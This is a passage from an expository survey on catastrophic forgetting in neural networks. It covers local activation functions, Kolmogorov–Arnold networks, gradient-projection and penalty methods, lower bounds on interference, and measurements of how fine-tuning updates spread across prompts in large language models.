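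Lan and colleagues also tested a correction at a single point. They trained an elephant network and a ReLU network on the sine curve in the ordinary way until both fitted it well. They then changed the target at x = 1.5 from −1 to −1.5 and trained on that point alone. Both networks learned the new value, but the ReLU network's predictions changed across the whole interval, while the elephant network's changed mainly in a small area around 1.5. The paper shows this in a plot of each network but does not measure the total change.

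### Learning new classes without revisiting old ones

Lan and Mahmood next tested elephant functions on Split MNIST, in which a network learns handwritten digits two classes at a time and must then tell all ten apart. Their networks trained on each image once, stored no old images and got no signal when the classes changed. The results below are test accuracies for networks whose last hidden layer had 1,000 or 10,000 units.

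| Network | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, one hidden layer | 0.665 | 0.621 |
| Elephant, one hidden layer | 0.723 | 0.802 |
| Plain convolutional | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| Elephant convolutional | 0.732 | 0.850 |
| FlyModel | 0.77 | 0.91 |

FlyModel, a sparse network inspired by the fruit fly brain, was the most accurate, but using it requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. Lan and Mahmood took its scores from an earlier paper. They also tried a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. This version scored 0.708 with 1,000 units in one hidden layer and 0.609 with 10,000, below the elephant network both times.

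Widening the hidden layer helped the elephant network but not the plain one, which suggests that the elephant network used the extra units to keep the digits apart. But a wide layer does not always help this much. On Tiny ImageNet images, with features from a pretrained network, an elephant network with 10,000 units scored 0.241 and a plain one scored 0.249. With 100,000 units, the elephant network scored 0.350 and the plain one scored 0.264.

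Accuracy on photographs was low without pretrained features. On CIFAR-10, split in the same way, the 10,000-unit elephant network scored 0.239 and the plain network 0.173, where guessing would score 0.1. With features from a frozen pretrained network, the scores rose to 0.755 and 0.697. The pretrained features improved accuracy much more than the elephant functions did.

All these networks used elephant functions only in the last hidden layer. In early tests on Split MNIST, replacing every activation function with an elephant function worsened performance. Lan and Mahmood suspect that the networks lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. This would fit the function's shape. Each elephant unit blocks most of the gradient to earlier layers unless its input is near one of the function's edges, and several such layers in a row would block even more.

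### Reinforcement learning with little memory

DQN agents usually reduce forgetting by storing past experience in a replay buffer and training on random samples from it. Lan and colleagues tested whether local updates could replace some of this memory. They varied the buffer's size from 10,000 transitions down to 32, enough for only one training batch, and compared six activation functions on four simple tasks with ten runs each.

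Agents with elephant functions kept high scores in all four tasks as the buffer shrank, while the other agents' scores fell sharply. In Lan and Mahmood's earlier experiments, elephant agents with a buffer of 32 roughly matched ordinary agents with a buffer of 10,000 on every task except Pixelcopter.

Lan and colleagues tested DQN and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on ten Atari games. The agents had a full buffer of a million transitions and trained for 50 million frames. The table gives average final scores over five runs, and higher is better.

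| Game | DQN, ReLU | DQN, elephant | Rainbow, ReLU | Rainbow, elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 309 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
| Battlezone | 21,664 | 26,176 | 24,104 | 19,600 |
| Bowling | 44 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Double Dunk | −1.9 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Frostbite | 3,074 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 12,996 | 28,411 | 24,583 | 25,421 |
| Name This Game | 3,573 | 4,847 | 12,321 | 11,384 |
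| Phoenix | 4,346 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| Q*bert | 11,081 | 15,454 | 14,477 | 16,160 |
| River Raid | 9,560 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |

With DQN, elephant functions beat ReLU on eight games, tied on Bowling and lost on Double Dunk. With Rainbow, they averaged lower than ReLU on five of the ten games, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all five. The intervals are separate only on Frostbite, Phoenix and Q*bert, where elephant functions won. The benefit was much less consistent with Rainbow, possibly because the Rainbow agents kept their default initial biases instead of the wide spread that the DQN agents used.

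Fuzzy tiling did worse than ReLU on most of these games, although with DQN it had the best score of all on Phoenix (14,055). Lan and colleagues followed Pan and colleagues in using a tile range of ±20 throughout. Pan and colleagues had found that this range worked poorly in LunarLander, and choosing a range for each game might have narrowed the gap.

To check whether elephant functions made updates more local, Lan and colleagues sampled 32 training examples halfway through DQN training and again near the end. They computed the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients for every pair of examples and plotted the values as a heatmap. In Amidar, the values for different examples were close to zero with elephant functions, while some were clearly non-zero with ReLU. This supports the proposed mechanism, but some of the values that disappeared were positive, meaning that an update on one example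 would also have helped the other. The heatmaps can't show whether the agent scored higher because there was less interference or for some other reason.

The width a was the parameter whose best value differed so much between Battlezone and Q*bert. In most of the reinforcement learning experiments it was only a starting value, and each unit then learned its own width and height. The steepness d mattered less, and small values generally worked well.

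Elephant functions had no clear advantage with policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of relying only on value estimates. On six simulated robot tasks, they performed better than the default tanh function in most cases with one such method, proximal policy optimization. With another, soft actor-critic, they performed about as well as ReLU on four tasks, slightly worse on one and much better on one. On a real robot arm, the agent learned faster with elephant functions than with ReLU when the buffer held 2,000 transitions, but not when it held 200,000.

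No independent group appears to have published a replication or critique of these experiments, so the evidence for elephant functions comes from the researchers who designed them.

### Splines and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Recent work on local architectures mostly uses splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces. A spline can be written as a weighted sum of bumps that are each non-zero only over a short interval, so changing one weight changes the curve only on that bump's interval. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) put a learnable spline on every connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight.

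*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Rahman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests KANs on addition tasks much like those of McCloskey and Cohen. The network learned to add one to each digit from 1 to 9, then two, and so on up to five. When it processed binary numbers bit by bit, it forgot almost nothing, and the loss on earlier tasks rose by less than 0.000001. But this version of the task has only eight possible inputs (two bits and a carry), and six of them already occur when adding one, so later tasks mostly repeated what the network had learned.

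With decimal numbers, learning each new task clearly worsened performance on the earlier ones. Forgetting was milder when the splines had more, narrower bumps, as we would expect from the kernel. Rahman and colleagues also found that KANs remained prone to forgetting in image classification and language modelling.

They attribute this to the higher dimension of such data, but their mathematics doesn't clearly support that explanation. Their bound on forgetting is proportional to r raised to the sum of the two tasks' dimensions, where r is the radius of the region in which a connection is active. The bound grows with dimension only if r is greater than 1, and shrinks if r is less than 1.

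Adding a KAN layer to an existing image classifier can make forgetting worse. *KAC* (2025) reports that replacing the usual linear output layer with a conventional KAN layer led to severe forgetting. It attributes this to a single spline layer fitting high-dimensional features too poorly for its locality to help.

*KAN-CL* (Cheon, 2026) obtained better results by combining a KAN output stage with explicit protection for old weights. It estimates how much each spline weight mattered for earlier tasks and holds the important ones near their old values. It also applies EWC to the convolutional network that supplies the features. Cheon reports that forgetting fell by 88% on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, and by 93% on CIFAR-100 split into ten, compared with a KAN baseline.

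The splines themselves probably account for only part of this reduction. The kernel between tasks, scaled by its size within each task, was just 6% to 18% smaller for the KAN stage than for an ordinary stage with the same number of weights. The bumps were also wide, spanning up to four of each spline's five intervals, so two feature values shared a bump unless one was in the lowest fifth of the range and the other in the highest.

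KANs are also not entirely local, because each connection includes a weight on a smooth, ReLU-like curve that is non-zero almost everywhere. As Cheon acknowledges, the proof that locality lasts throughout training holds strictly only when the inputs to the splines are fixed. In the full system, those inputs change as the convolutional network learns, so an update can move an old input onto different bumps.

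### Why locality in each coordinate is not enough

Even with very narrow bumps, a spline on a single coordinate gives the same output for any two inputs that match on that coordinate. Van Deventer and Bosman studied how much this matters. They first used a grid-counting argument, like the earlier one for a ten-dimensional cube, to show how many weights full locality requires. If all gradients are non-zero, and inputs that differ by more than δ in at least one coordinate have orthogonal gradients, the number of weights must grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

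They then required orthogonal gradients only for inputs that differ by more than δ in every coordinate. A sum of one-variable splines, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, meets this weaker condition. With ten coordinates and δ = 0.05, it needs 830 weights, while a lookup table needs about 10 trillion. But a correction at (0.5, 0.5) also changes the prediction at (0.5, 0.9), because both inputs use the same part of f₁. The affected inputs form a cross that extends to the edges of the input range.

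A sum of this kind cannot represent functions such as products of coordinates, so van Deventer and Bosman designed a more flexible network, the ABEL-Spline, which adds exponentials of such sums. They trained it and several other models for one step on a random point in a square with sides of length 1. For the ABEL-Spline, about 80% of the total change in predictions fell on inputs more than 0.1 away from that point in at least one coordinate.

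The total change was about 55 times larger for a wide ReLU network than for the ABEL-Spline, but this comparison doesn't hold the size of the correction fixed. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, here 0.001, regardless of the size of the error. A network with more such weights can therefore also change more at the training point.

In a longer test, the models learned the function sin(4πx₁) · sin(4πx₂) on 16 regions of the square, one region at a time. The lookup table retained all 16, while the ABEL-Spline and the ReLU networks retained only about the last two. The cross-shaped changes from training on later regions had overwritten what the models learned on earlier ones.

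Van Deventer and Bosman conclude that the weaker form of locality is not enough, and conjecture that networks of practical size also need changes to their training data or learning algorithm. They tried pseudo-rehearsal, in which they mixed each new region's data with the network's own earlier predictions at 1,000 random inputs. With this method, the ABEL-Spline and both ReLU networks learned the whole function.

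## What if only stored examples are protected?

Van Deventer and Bosman's pseudo-rehearsal held the network's predictions steady on 1,000 chosen inputs and let its predictions on all other inputs change. Many continual learning methods do this with real data, storing some past examples (the protected set) and trying to preserve the network's behaviour on those alone. Zero forgetting then requires only that an update on x_t changes no prediction in the protected set.

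An ordinary gradient step usually violates even this weaker condition, so these methods alter the step. The altered step can still change predictions at every input outside the stored set, so generalisation remains possible.

### Gradient projection

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD; Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) removes the part of each step that would change predictions on stored examples. To first order, a weight change Δw changes the prediction at a stored input x_i by ∇f(x_i) · Δw, so the step must be orthogonal to every stored gradient ∇f(x_i).

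OGD first turns the stored gradients into mutually orthogonal vectors v₁, v₂, and so on, by subtracting from each gradient its projections onto the vectors before it. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new example, the method replaces it with

g̃ = g − Σ_i (g · v_i / |v_i|²) v_i

and takes the step Δw = −αg̃. To first order, this step changes the new example's loss by −α|g̃|², which is never positive. A small enough step therefore still reduces the loss, unless g̃ is zero.

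For example, suppose the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at zero, and the stored input is (1, 0), where the model correctly predicts 0. The new example is (1, 1), with a target of 1. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). This fits the new example but raises the prediction at (1, 0) to 0.5. OGD removes the part of the step along (1, 0), so only w₂ moves. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (0, 1), which fits the new example and leaves the stored prediction at 0.

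The projected step moves the prediction at (0, 1), which is not in the protected set, from 0 to 1, while the plain step would have moved it only to 0.5. As in the earlier two-weight example, such a change can be an improvement. But if the right answer at (0, 1) is 0, protecting one old example has doubled the error on another.

A modified kernel gives the effect of a projected step on any input:

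K_S(x, x_t) = K(x, x_t) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x_t)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each stored input, and K without arguments is the matrix of kernel values among the stored inputs, which must be invertible. K_S is zero whenever x is a stored input. In the example, K_S(x, x_t) is 1 at both (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the predictions at these two points change by the same amount.

The model can now correct its error on the new example only if K_S(x_t, x_t) is non-zero. It is zero when the new gradient is a linear combination of the stored ones. If the model also stores (0, 1), the stored gradients span the whole two-dimensional weight space, so g̃ is zero and no update is possible. A model with P weights can protect at most P − 1 linearly independent gradients and still learn something.

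### What the stored gradients cost

A stored gradient has one entry per weight, so it takes as much memory as the network itself. Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on a network with about 90,000 weights and stored 200 gradients per task. Those gradients take over 100 times as much memory as the 200 images of digits they came from. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the time for each update also grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

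A classifier with ten outputs has ten gradients per example. To save memory, Farajtabar and colleagues kept only the gradient of the output for the correct class, which worked slightly better in their tests than averaging the ten outputs. The other nine outputs are then not directly protected, although they also affect which class the network chooses.

The stored gradients also go out of date as the weights change. OGD computes them at the end of each task and cannot recompute them later because it doesn't keep the data. Even an up-to-date gradient protects a prediction only to first order, so an orthogonal step can still change the prediction, as in the earlier model with f(x) = w₂ + w₁².

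In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove that OGD is robust to forgetting when the kernel stays fixed, and stress that changes in the kernel matter in practice. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD perform worse, because they move the weights out of the region where the stored gradients are accurate.

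### Projection layer by layer

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy introduced in 2021, stores directions for each layer instead of gradients for the whole network. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If a change ΔW satisfies ΔW h = 0 for the input that a stored example sends to the layer, the layer's output for that example stays the same. If G is the gradient for W, and the columns of M are orthonormal vectors that span the stored inputs to the layer, the projected step is

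ΔW = −α · G(I − MMᵀ)

When every layer follows this rule and M covers the stored inputs completely, the protection is exact. The first layer's output for a stored example doesn't change, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on up to the final prediction. This holds for steps of any size, whereas OGD's guarantee is only first-order.

The rule is also stricter than necessary, because it forbids changes in one layer that another layer could cancel. A layer with 100 inputs has only 100 independent input directions, so it stops learning once the stored examples span them all. GPM therefore protects only the directions that account for most of the layer's activity on old tasks, so its protection is only approximate.

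### Allowing old losses to fall

Projection preserves wrong predictions along with right ones. Suppose the model above has stored (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a target of 0.5, but still predicts 0 for both. The plain step to (0.5, 0.5) would fit both stored examples and the new one. OGD blocks this step because it would change both stored predictions.

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), a 2017 method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, allows the step because it protects losses instead of predictions. It stores examples from each old task k and computes the gradient g_k of their loss at the current weights. It then finds the vector g̃ closest to the plain gradient g for which

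g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

By the sign rule for transfer and interference, a small step along −g̃ then lowers each old loss or leaves it the same, to first order. If the plain gradient g already meets the condition, GEM uses it unchanged. If there is only one old task and its gradient g_k conflicts with g, GEM subtracts from g its projection onto g_k, much as OGD would.

A-GEM, a version that takes less computation, uses one inequality for a sample of the stored examples, so some old losses can rise as long as the sample's average does not. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) writes all these methods as one problem of finding the step closest to the plain gradient step under a list of constraints. The constraints are equalities in OGD and GPM, and a single inequality in A-GEM.

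The inequality can fail to protect examples that the network has already learned well. A loss gradient is the error times the output gradient, so it is zero when the error is zero. In the first example, where the prediction of 0 at (1, 0) is correct, GEM's condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. This allows the plain step, which changes the old prediction from 0 to 0.5. Farajtabar and colleagues give this as their reason for storing gradients of outputs.

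Small steps reduce the problem because GEM recomputes its gradients at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1). The old example now has an error, so the constraint takes effect and only w₂ moves from then on. Training ends near (0.1, 0.9), where the prediction on the old example is 0.1.

Farajtabar and colleagues compared these approaches on sequences of five handwritten-digit tasks. In Permuted MNIST, each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels. In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the digits 10 degrees further than the previous one. In Split MNIST, each task uses two digits and has its own output layer. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task after training on all five.

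| Method | Permuted | Rotated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.6 | 62.9 | 88.2 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 61.9 | 90.2 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 72.6 | 92.9 |
| OGD | 79.5 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Training on all tasks together | 93.2 | 92.1 | 99.6 |

OGD did best on two of the three sequences but still forgot a good deal on the permuted and rotated digits. In separate two-task tests, every method failed badly when the second task rotated the digits by more than 90 degrees. The Split MNIST test is also easier than the one Lan and Mahmood used, because their network had to tell all ten digits apart with a single output layer.

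### Rewards and penalties instead of constraints

Meta-Experience Replay, the method of Riemer and colleagues, imposes no constraint on individual steps. It mixes stored examples with new ones and aims to minimise, averaged over pairs of examples i and j,

L_i + L_j − β · ∇L_i · ∇L_j

where β sets the size of the reward for aligned gradients. Any single update may still damage any old example.

Computing the gradient of the reward directly would require second derivatives. Riemer and colleagues avoid this with a technique from meta-learning. They take several steps, each on a single example, and then move the weights only part of the way to where those steps ended. When two steps with learning rate α follow each other, the second uses a gradient computed after the first has moved the weights. Averaged over the two possible orders, this adds (α²/2) · ∇(∇L_i · ∇L_j) to the movement, which pushes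 the weights towards better alignment between the two gradients.

The inner product in the reward equals L′(x_i) · L′(x_j) · K(x_i, x_j), so it is also zero when either example has no error. In a linear model the kernel K is fixed, so the reward can change only through the errors. Optimising the reward can change how examples affect each other only in a network that learns its features.

A penalty on changed outputs adds a cost to the new loss whenever a stored prediction moves from its old value f₀(x_i):

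L_new + (λ/2) · Σ_i (f(x_i) − f₀(x_i))²

This permits any change, with a penalty scaled by λ. With only (1, 0) stored, the minimum is at weights (0, 1) for every positive λ, as with OGD. With (0, 1) stored as well, OGD could not change the weights, but the penalty allows a compromise. At λ = 1, both weights are 1/3, so the new prediction reaches 2/3 of its target and each stored prediction moves by 1/3.

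Penalising changes on only some old examples can harm others that would have been safe without any penalty. Bindra and Panwar show this in a three-layer linear network. Some of their replayed examples combined a feature that the new example affects with one that it doesn't. Correcting those examples adjusted both features, and the squared change on old examples that weren't replayed rose from almost zero to about 0.03. They prove that this effect disappears if the combinations cancel out over the whole replay set.

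### The minimum cost of a correction

In linear networks, fitting a new example must change old predictions by at least a certain amount. Bindra and Panwar measure this change with I, the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs on the old inputs. They call it interference, although it also counts helpful changes.

Suppose the new input x is a weighted sum of old inputs, x = a₁x₁ + … + a_nx_n. A linear network maps sums to sums, before and after the update, so the change Δ at x must equal the same weighted sum of the changes at the old inputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |Δ|² ≤ (a₁² + … + a_n²) · I. If several sets of weights produce x, the one with the smallest sum of squares gives the strongest bound:

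I ≥ |Δ|² / u, where u = xᵀG⁺x

Here G is the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over the old inputs, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse on the directions the old inputs span. The bound holds for every learning rule and step size, and also for networks with many linear layers. If the lower layers are frozen, the activities that reach the first trainable layer replace the inputs.

If the new input x is not a linear combination of the old inputs, it has a component orthogonal to all of them. An update along that component can fit the new example without changing the outputs for the old ones, provided that the layers above can produce the required output. The projected step in the earlier example is such an update. Once the old inputs span the whole input space, no new input has such a component.

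Leaving some of the error in place makes the correction cheaper. If e is the original error and M is the squared error that remains, the prediction has to move by at least |e| − √M, so

I ≥ (|e| − √M)² / u, for M no larger than |e|²

If an input of length 1 appears once among the old examples, overwriting its answer gives u = 1. Removing an error of 1 completely therefore causes forgetting of at least 1, while removing half of it causes at least 0.25. If the same input appears ten times, u falls to 0.1 and the full correction causes forgetting of at least 10, because ten stored answers must change.

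The output penalty reaches this bound exactly when it covers all the old examples and the network is wide enough. In the example with both (1, 0) and (0, 1) stored, u is 2. At λ = 1 the remaining error was 1/3, so the bound is (2/3)²/2 = 2/9. This equals the sum of the two squared changes, which are 1/9 each.

Plain gradient descent can cause much more forgetting than the minimum. With only (1, 0) stored, the plain step caused forgetting of 0.25 when zero was possible. When x is a combination of old inputs, a plain step that fully corrects a one-layer model causes at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times the minimum forgetting, where κ is the ratio of G's largest eigenvalue to its smallest non-zero one. This factor is 1 when the old inputs cover all their directions equally and rises to 25 when κ is about 98.

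Training several layers at once can cause forgetting even when the new input is orthogonal to all the old ones, as Mirzadeh and colleagues showed. Take the network f = a(x₁ + p·x₂), with a = 1 and p = 0, which predicts 1 for the old input (1, 0). The new example is (0, 1) with target 1. Training p alone raises it to 1 and leaves the old prediction unchanged. If both weights learn by very small gradient steps, Bindra and Panwar's analysis implies that a² − p² stays at 1. Training therefore ends at a = 1.27 and p = 0.79, and the old prediction rises to 1.27.

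### Confining change to the first layer

Bindra and Panwar tested whether confining updates to the first layer also protects old knowledge in a nonlinear network. They trained networks with three layers of weights to 99.2% accuracy on the digits 0 to 4. Each network then learned ten new images, two of each digit from 5 to 9, with the five old labels as their targets. They measured how much accuracy each network lost on the old digits and how accurately it classified 200 new-digit images it had not trained on.

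Three methods confined the changes mostly or entirely to the first layer. The first trained only that layer, and the second made the other layers learn 500 times more slowly. The third used predictive coding, with settings that pushed nearly all the change into the first layer. In predictive coding, the network adjusts its internal activities to fit the target before it changes any weights.

Another version of the experiment used orthogonalised images, made by removing the pixel patterns that account for 95% of the energy in the old digits. The table gives old-digit losses in percentage points, as medians over ten runs. Guessing would give 20% accuracy on new digits.

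| Training | Old-digit loss | New-digit accuracy | Old-digit loss, orthogonalised | New-digit accuracy, orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | – | 38.3% | – | 9.3% |
| All layers | 23.8 | 59.0% | 31.4 | 20.3% |
| First layer only | 0.70 | 48.0% | 0.0 | 12.0% |
| Other layers 500 times slower | 0.65 | 48.0% | 0.0 | 12.5% |
| Predictive coding | 0.45 | 43.0% | 0.0 | 12.0% |

On ordinary images, confining the change almost eliminated forgetting but also reduced generalisation. Full training raised accuracy on unseen images of the new digits by 20.7 points, while the confined methods raised it by 4.7 to 9.7 points. All of them fitted the ten training images about equally well, so the difference is in how well they generalised from those images. Predictive coding took about 80 times as long as training the first layer alone.

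With orthogonalised images, the confined networks lost nothing on the old digits but scored below chance on unseen new ones. They had memorised ten associations without learning a usable rule. Confinement can't fully explain the low score on new digits, because full training only reached chance. Removing the patterns that new digits share with old ones probably also removed much of what makes the new digits recognisable.

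### Predicting which outputs will change

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, by Hidekel and Raviv, gives a formula for how far old predictions will have moved by the end of training on a new task. It resembles the kernel-regression formula, but evaluates the result at old inputs:

change in old predictions ≈ −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

K_AB holds the kernel values between old and new inputs, and K_BB holds those among the new inputs. r_B lists the errors on the new task before training, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights. In the two-weight example, with (1, 0) as the old input and no penalty, K_AB is 1, K_BB is 2 and r_B is −1, so the formula correctly gives a change of 0.5.

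The formula assumes squared error, a fixed kernel and training that runs to completion. It is exact if training updates only a linear output layer. For small networks trained on Split MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Hidekel and Raviv expect the formula to be less accurate when training updates every layer of a deep network.

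They also found that most of the forgetting lay in very few directions. In one Split MNIST test, the outputs on the old examples formed a list of 500 numbers, which could in principle change in 500 independent directions. Four directions accounted for 90% of the actual change, and one alone accounted for 78%. When the researchers put random errors of the same size into the formula, reaching 90% took 217 directions. The concentration therefore depends on the changes the new task requires as well as on the kernel.

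This suggests penalising only changes along the directions in which old outputs move most easily, which are the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for the old examples. They compared this spectral penalty with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in all the outputs on stored inputs. In these tests, one output layer had to distinguish all the classes. Forgetting is the average drop in a task's accuracy, in percentage points.

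| Method | Split MNIST accuracy | Split MNIST forgetting | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7% | 99.6 | 17.5% | 85.8 |
| EWC | 19.8% | 99.5 | 18.7% | 88.7 |
| LwF | 80.3% | 23.9 | 29.0% | 77.4 |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9% | 11.3 | 32.0% | 51.6 |

On Split MNIST, the network with the spectral penalty forgot less than half as much as the one with LwF but was less accurate. It appears to have had less to forget because it had learned the tasks less well in the first place. If the forgetting score averages over the four tasks before the last, adding back the lost accuracy gives each network's average accuracy just after learning each task. This is about 99% for LwF and for the unprotected network, but only 87% for the spectral penalty.

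The ranking also depends on the settings. With 50 stored examples and 50 protected directions, the spectral penalty reached 84.6% and LwF reached 80.3%. With 200 stored examples, LwF led 92.4% to 88.3%. Like OGD's gradients, the protected directions go out of date. After four more tasks, the leading directions had turned by an average of 26 degrees on Split MNIST and 34 degrees on CIFAR-10.

EWC's poor scores are partly due to the shared output layer. In a two-task test, it classified 98.7% of old digits as new ones. When the researchers considered only the outputs for old digits, its accuracy on those digits was 84.4%. The network could still tell the old digits apart, but its outputs for the new digits had grown larger than those for the old ones.

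Hidekel and Raviv also report that GPM reached only about 10% on CIFAR-100 with a frozen pretrained network, against 40% for the spectral penalty and LwF. They argue that GPM protects directions in weight space, while forgetting happens in output space. But this test trained only a linear output layer, and in that case their own equations match each leading output direction to one direction in weight space, so protecting either one protects the other. The gap more likely comes from how many directions GPM protected, or from its forbidding changes rather than penalising them.

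### When old and new tasks conflict

Projection can fit a new task without any forgetting only if some set of weights suits both the old and new tasks. Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026), in *PMF-CL*, point out that tasks rarely share such a solution. They aim instead for a Pareto-optimal compromise, where no task's loss can fall without another's rising. For linear regression, their method finds the same compromise as training on all the tasks together. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but it does grow with the square of the number of weights, so the small network in the OGD experiments would require storing about 8 billion numbers.

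Störk measured what projection does when two tasks conflict over shared features. Plain training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Projection kept the old loss at zero but left the same 13.94 as unlearned error on the new task. In a related test that varied the overlap between tasks, the best compromise halved the total. The minimum-cost formula gives the same saving for an error of 1 and u = 1. Putting all the error on one task gives a total of 1, while splitting it evenly gives 0.25 on each, or 0.5 in total.

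Störk's own method is meant to project only where tasks conflict. It compares the new task's features with those of each old task. If their similarity is above a threshold, the update can change the shared features; otherwise, the method projects them out. In simulations with limited data, sharing helped when the similarity between the two tasks' targets was above about 0.26 and hurt when it was lower.

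The default version of the algorithm, however, measures similarity by how much the two tasks' features overlap, without using their targets. Two tasks with identical inputs and opposite targets would count as fully aligned, so the method would leave the old task unprotected where the conflict is greatest. Störk also describes a version that compares loss gradients, as GEM does, and recommends it for language models.

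## How far does one update spread in a large language model?

Protecting stored examples requires a list of what to protect, but nobody has a complete list of what a large language model has learned. Researchers have therefore measured how far updates spread in these models and looked for ways to limit the spread.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities must sum to 1, so an update that raises one token's probability after a prompt must lower the probability of other tokens after that same prompt, whatever it does to other prompts.

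### Competition between answers to one prompt

The model computes a number called a logit for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability. Its derivative with respect to the logits is π − e, where π is the list of predicted probabilities and e is a one-hot vector marking the correct token.

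Suppose a lookup table stores three logits for each prompt, one for each possible answer, and all of them start at zero. One gradient step towards the first answer, with a learning rate of 1, changes the three logits by 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The probabilities go from 0.33 each to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. No model can have zero forgetting between the answers to one prompt, because their probabilities must sum to 1 and raising one lowers others. Predictions for other prompts don't change, so the table has zero forgetting between prompts.

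### The one-step decomposition

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the one-step formula to probabilities. After a small step on the prompt x_t, the log-probabilities of the next token at another prompt x change by

Δ log π(x) ≈ −α · A(x) · K(x, x_t) · G(x_t)

With a vocabulary of V tokens, the terms are:

| Term | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|
| G(x_t) = π(x_t) − e | V numbers | The error at the trained prompt, in place of L′ |
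| K(x, x_t) | V by V | The gradient kernel, with one entry for each pair of logits |
| A(x) = I − 1π(x)ᵀ | V by V | Turns changes in logits at x into changes in log-probabilities |

Here 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by A subtracts from each logit change the average change, weighted by the current probabilities at x. If an update raises every logit at x by the same amount, the result is zero. The probabilities at x can therefore stay the same to first order even when the kernel is not zero.

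When an answer has several tokens, the input at each position is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the effects of all the training tokens add up. Ren and Sutherland apply the formula over many steps by assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

The analysis was tested on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. The probabilities of various other responses to 500 of those prompts were measured every 25 updates.

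The trained responses became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions, which the models never trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. In the formula, learning a response raises the probability of similar ones through the kernel, but this effect weakens as the error shrinks, and the trained response's growing share of the total probability then lowers theirs. Responses with their words shuffled became less likely from the start.

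The models also kept becoming more likely to answer one training question with the preferred response to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers a question with material from a different one. They also found that the models treated all text written by ChatGPT as similar, regardless of its meaning.

Most of these measurements compare different answers to prompts used in training, so they are better evidence about competition and similarity between answers than about how far an update spreads across prompts.

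When training lowers one answer's probability, competition between answers can lower the probability of others too. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and one step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the third. The probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer loses more than half its probability although the step did not target it, and the most likely answer gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

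During direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, almost every tracked response became less likely, including the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. Training the model on both responses before DPO raised the probability of the rejected ones and weakened this effect. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary model's when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude 3 was.

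Later work applies the same decomposition to other kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends it to a reinforcement learning method and derives a score to spot harmful tokens before an update. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the token-level kernel to work out how fine-tuning changes a measure of a model's alignment.

### How a newly learned text spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) directly measured how far updates spread across prompts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They generated 1,320 short texts, from plain facts to nonsense, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

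They trained a model on each text separately, using the text to replace one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then gave the model prompts that shared the text's theme but were otherwise unrelated to it, such as "The color of polluted water is". After learning the hurricane text, the model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as "vermilion".

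Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging over the test prompts. A keyword can score high and still be unlikely, since a rise from 0.0001% to 0.01% counts as a factor of 100. But when they sampled text from the models, the keyword also appeared more often. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries.

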